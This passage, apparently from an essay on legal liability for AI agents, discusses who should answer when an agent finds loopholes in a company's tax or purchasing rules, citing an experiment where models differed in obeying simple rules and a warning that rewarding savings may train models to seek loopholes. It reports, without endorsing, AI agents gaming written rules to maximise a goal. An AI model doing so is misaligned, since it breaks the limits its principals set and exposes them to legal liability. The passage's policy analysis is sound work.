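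When an AI system finds a loophole in a company's own tax or purchasing, the responsible party will usually be the company, because it chose the goal, could have reviewed the plan and kept the savings. A more useful principle from agency law holds people liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising those who act for them. The choice of model matters because the twelve models in the purchasing experiment differed widely in whether they obeyed simple rules, so a company that gives legal duties to a model without testing it for this is taking an avoidable risk.

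Developers should be responsible for what only they can control or see. A developer may be able to see the same trick across thousands of customers, where a single company might notice only one odd transaction. Liu and colleagues warn particularly about training models on the results of real use. If a developer rewards a model whenever customers save money, it may unintentionally train the model to find loopholes, and its customers would have no way to know.

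One reasonable rule would require the company to give back whatever it gained from a scheme that a court rejects, whether or not anyone was at fault. A fine would follow only if the company or the developer had been careless or let the scheme continue after learning of it. A company that knowingly approved the scheme would be treated like any other tax avoider.

Companies will reply that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do, and American agency law generally limits liability for negligence to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits such unpredictable agents. The limit may matter less for loopholes than for other harms. A company cannot predict which loophole an agent will find, but after experiments like these it has good reason to expect that an agent told to maximise savings under written rules will find one.

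Holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care can also backfire. Agency law expects more from those with special skills, so an AI agent sold as a tax specialist might have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same work. Kolt worries that large developers would then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to firms with less money to spend on safety. Developers might also market a specialised product as a general one, as some providers of AI tutors could do under the EU's AI Act. Courts could avoid both problems by basing the standard on the task the agent performs rather than how it is marketed.
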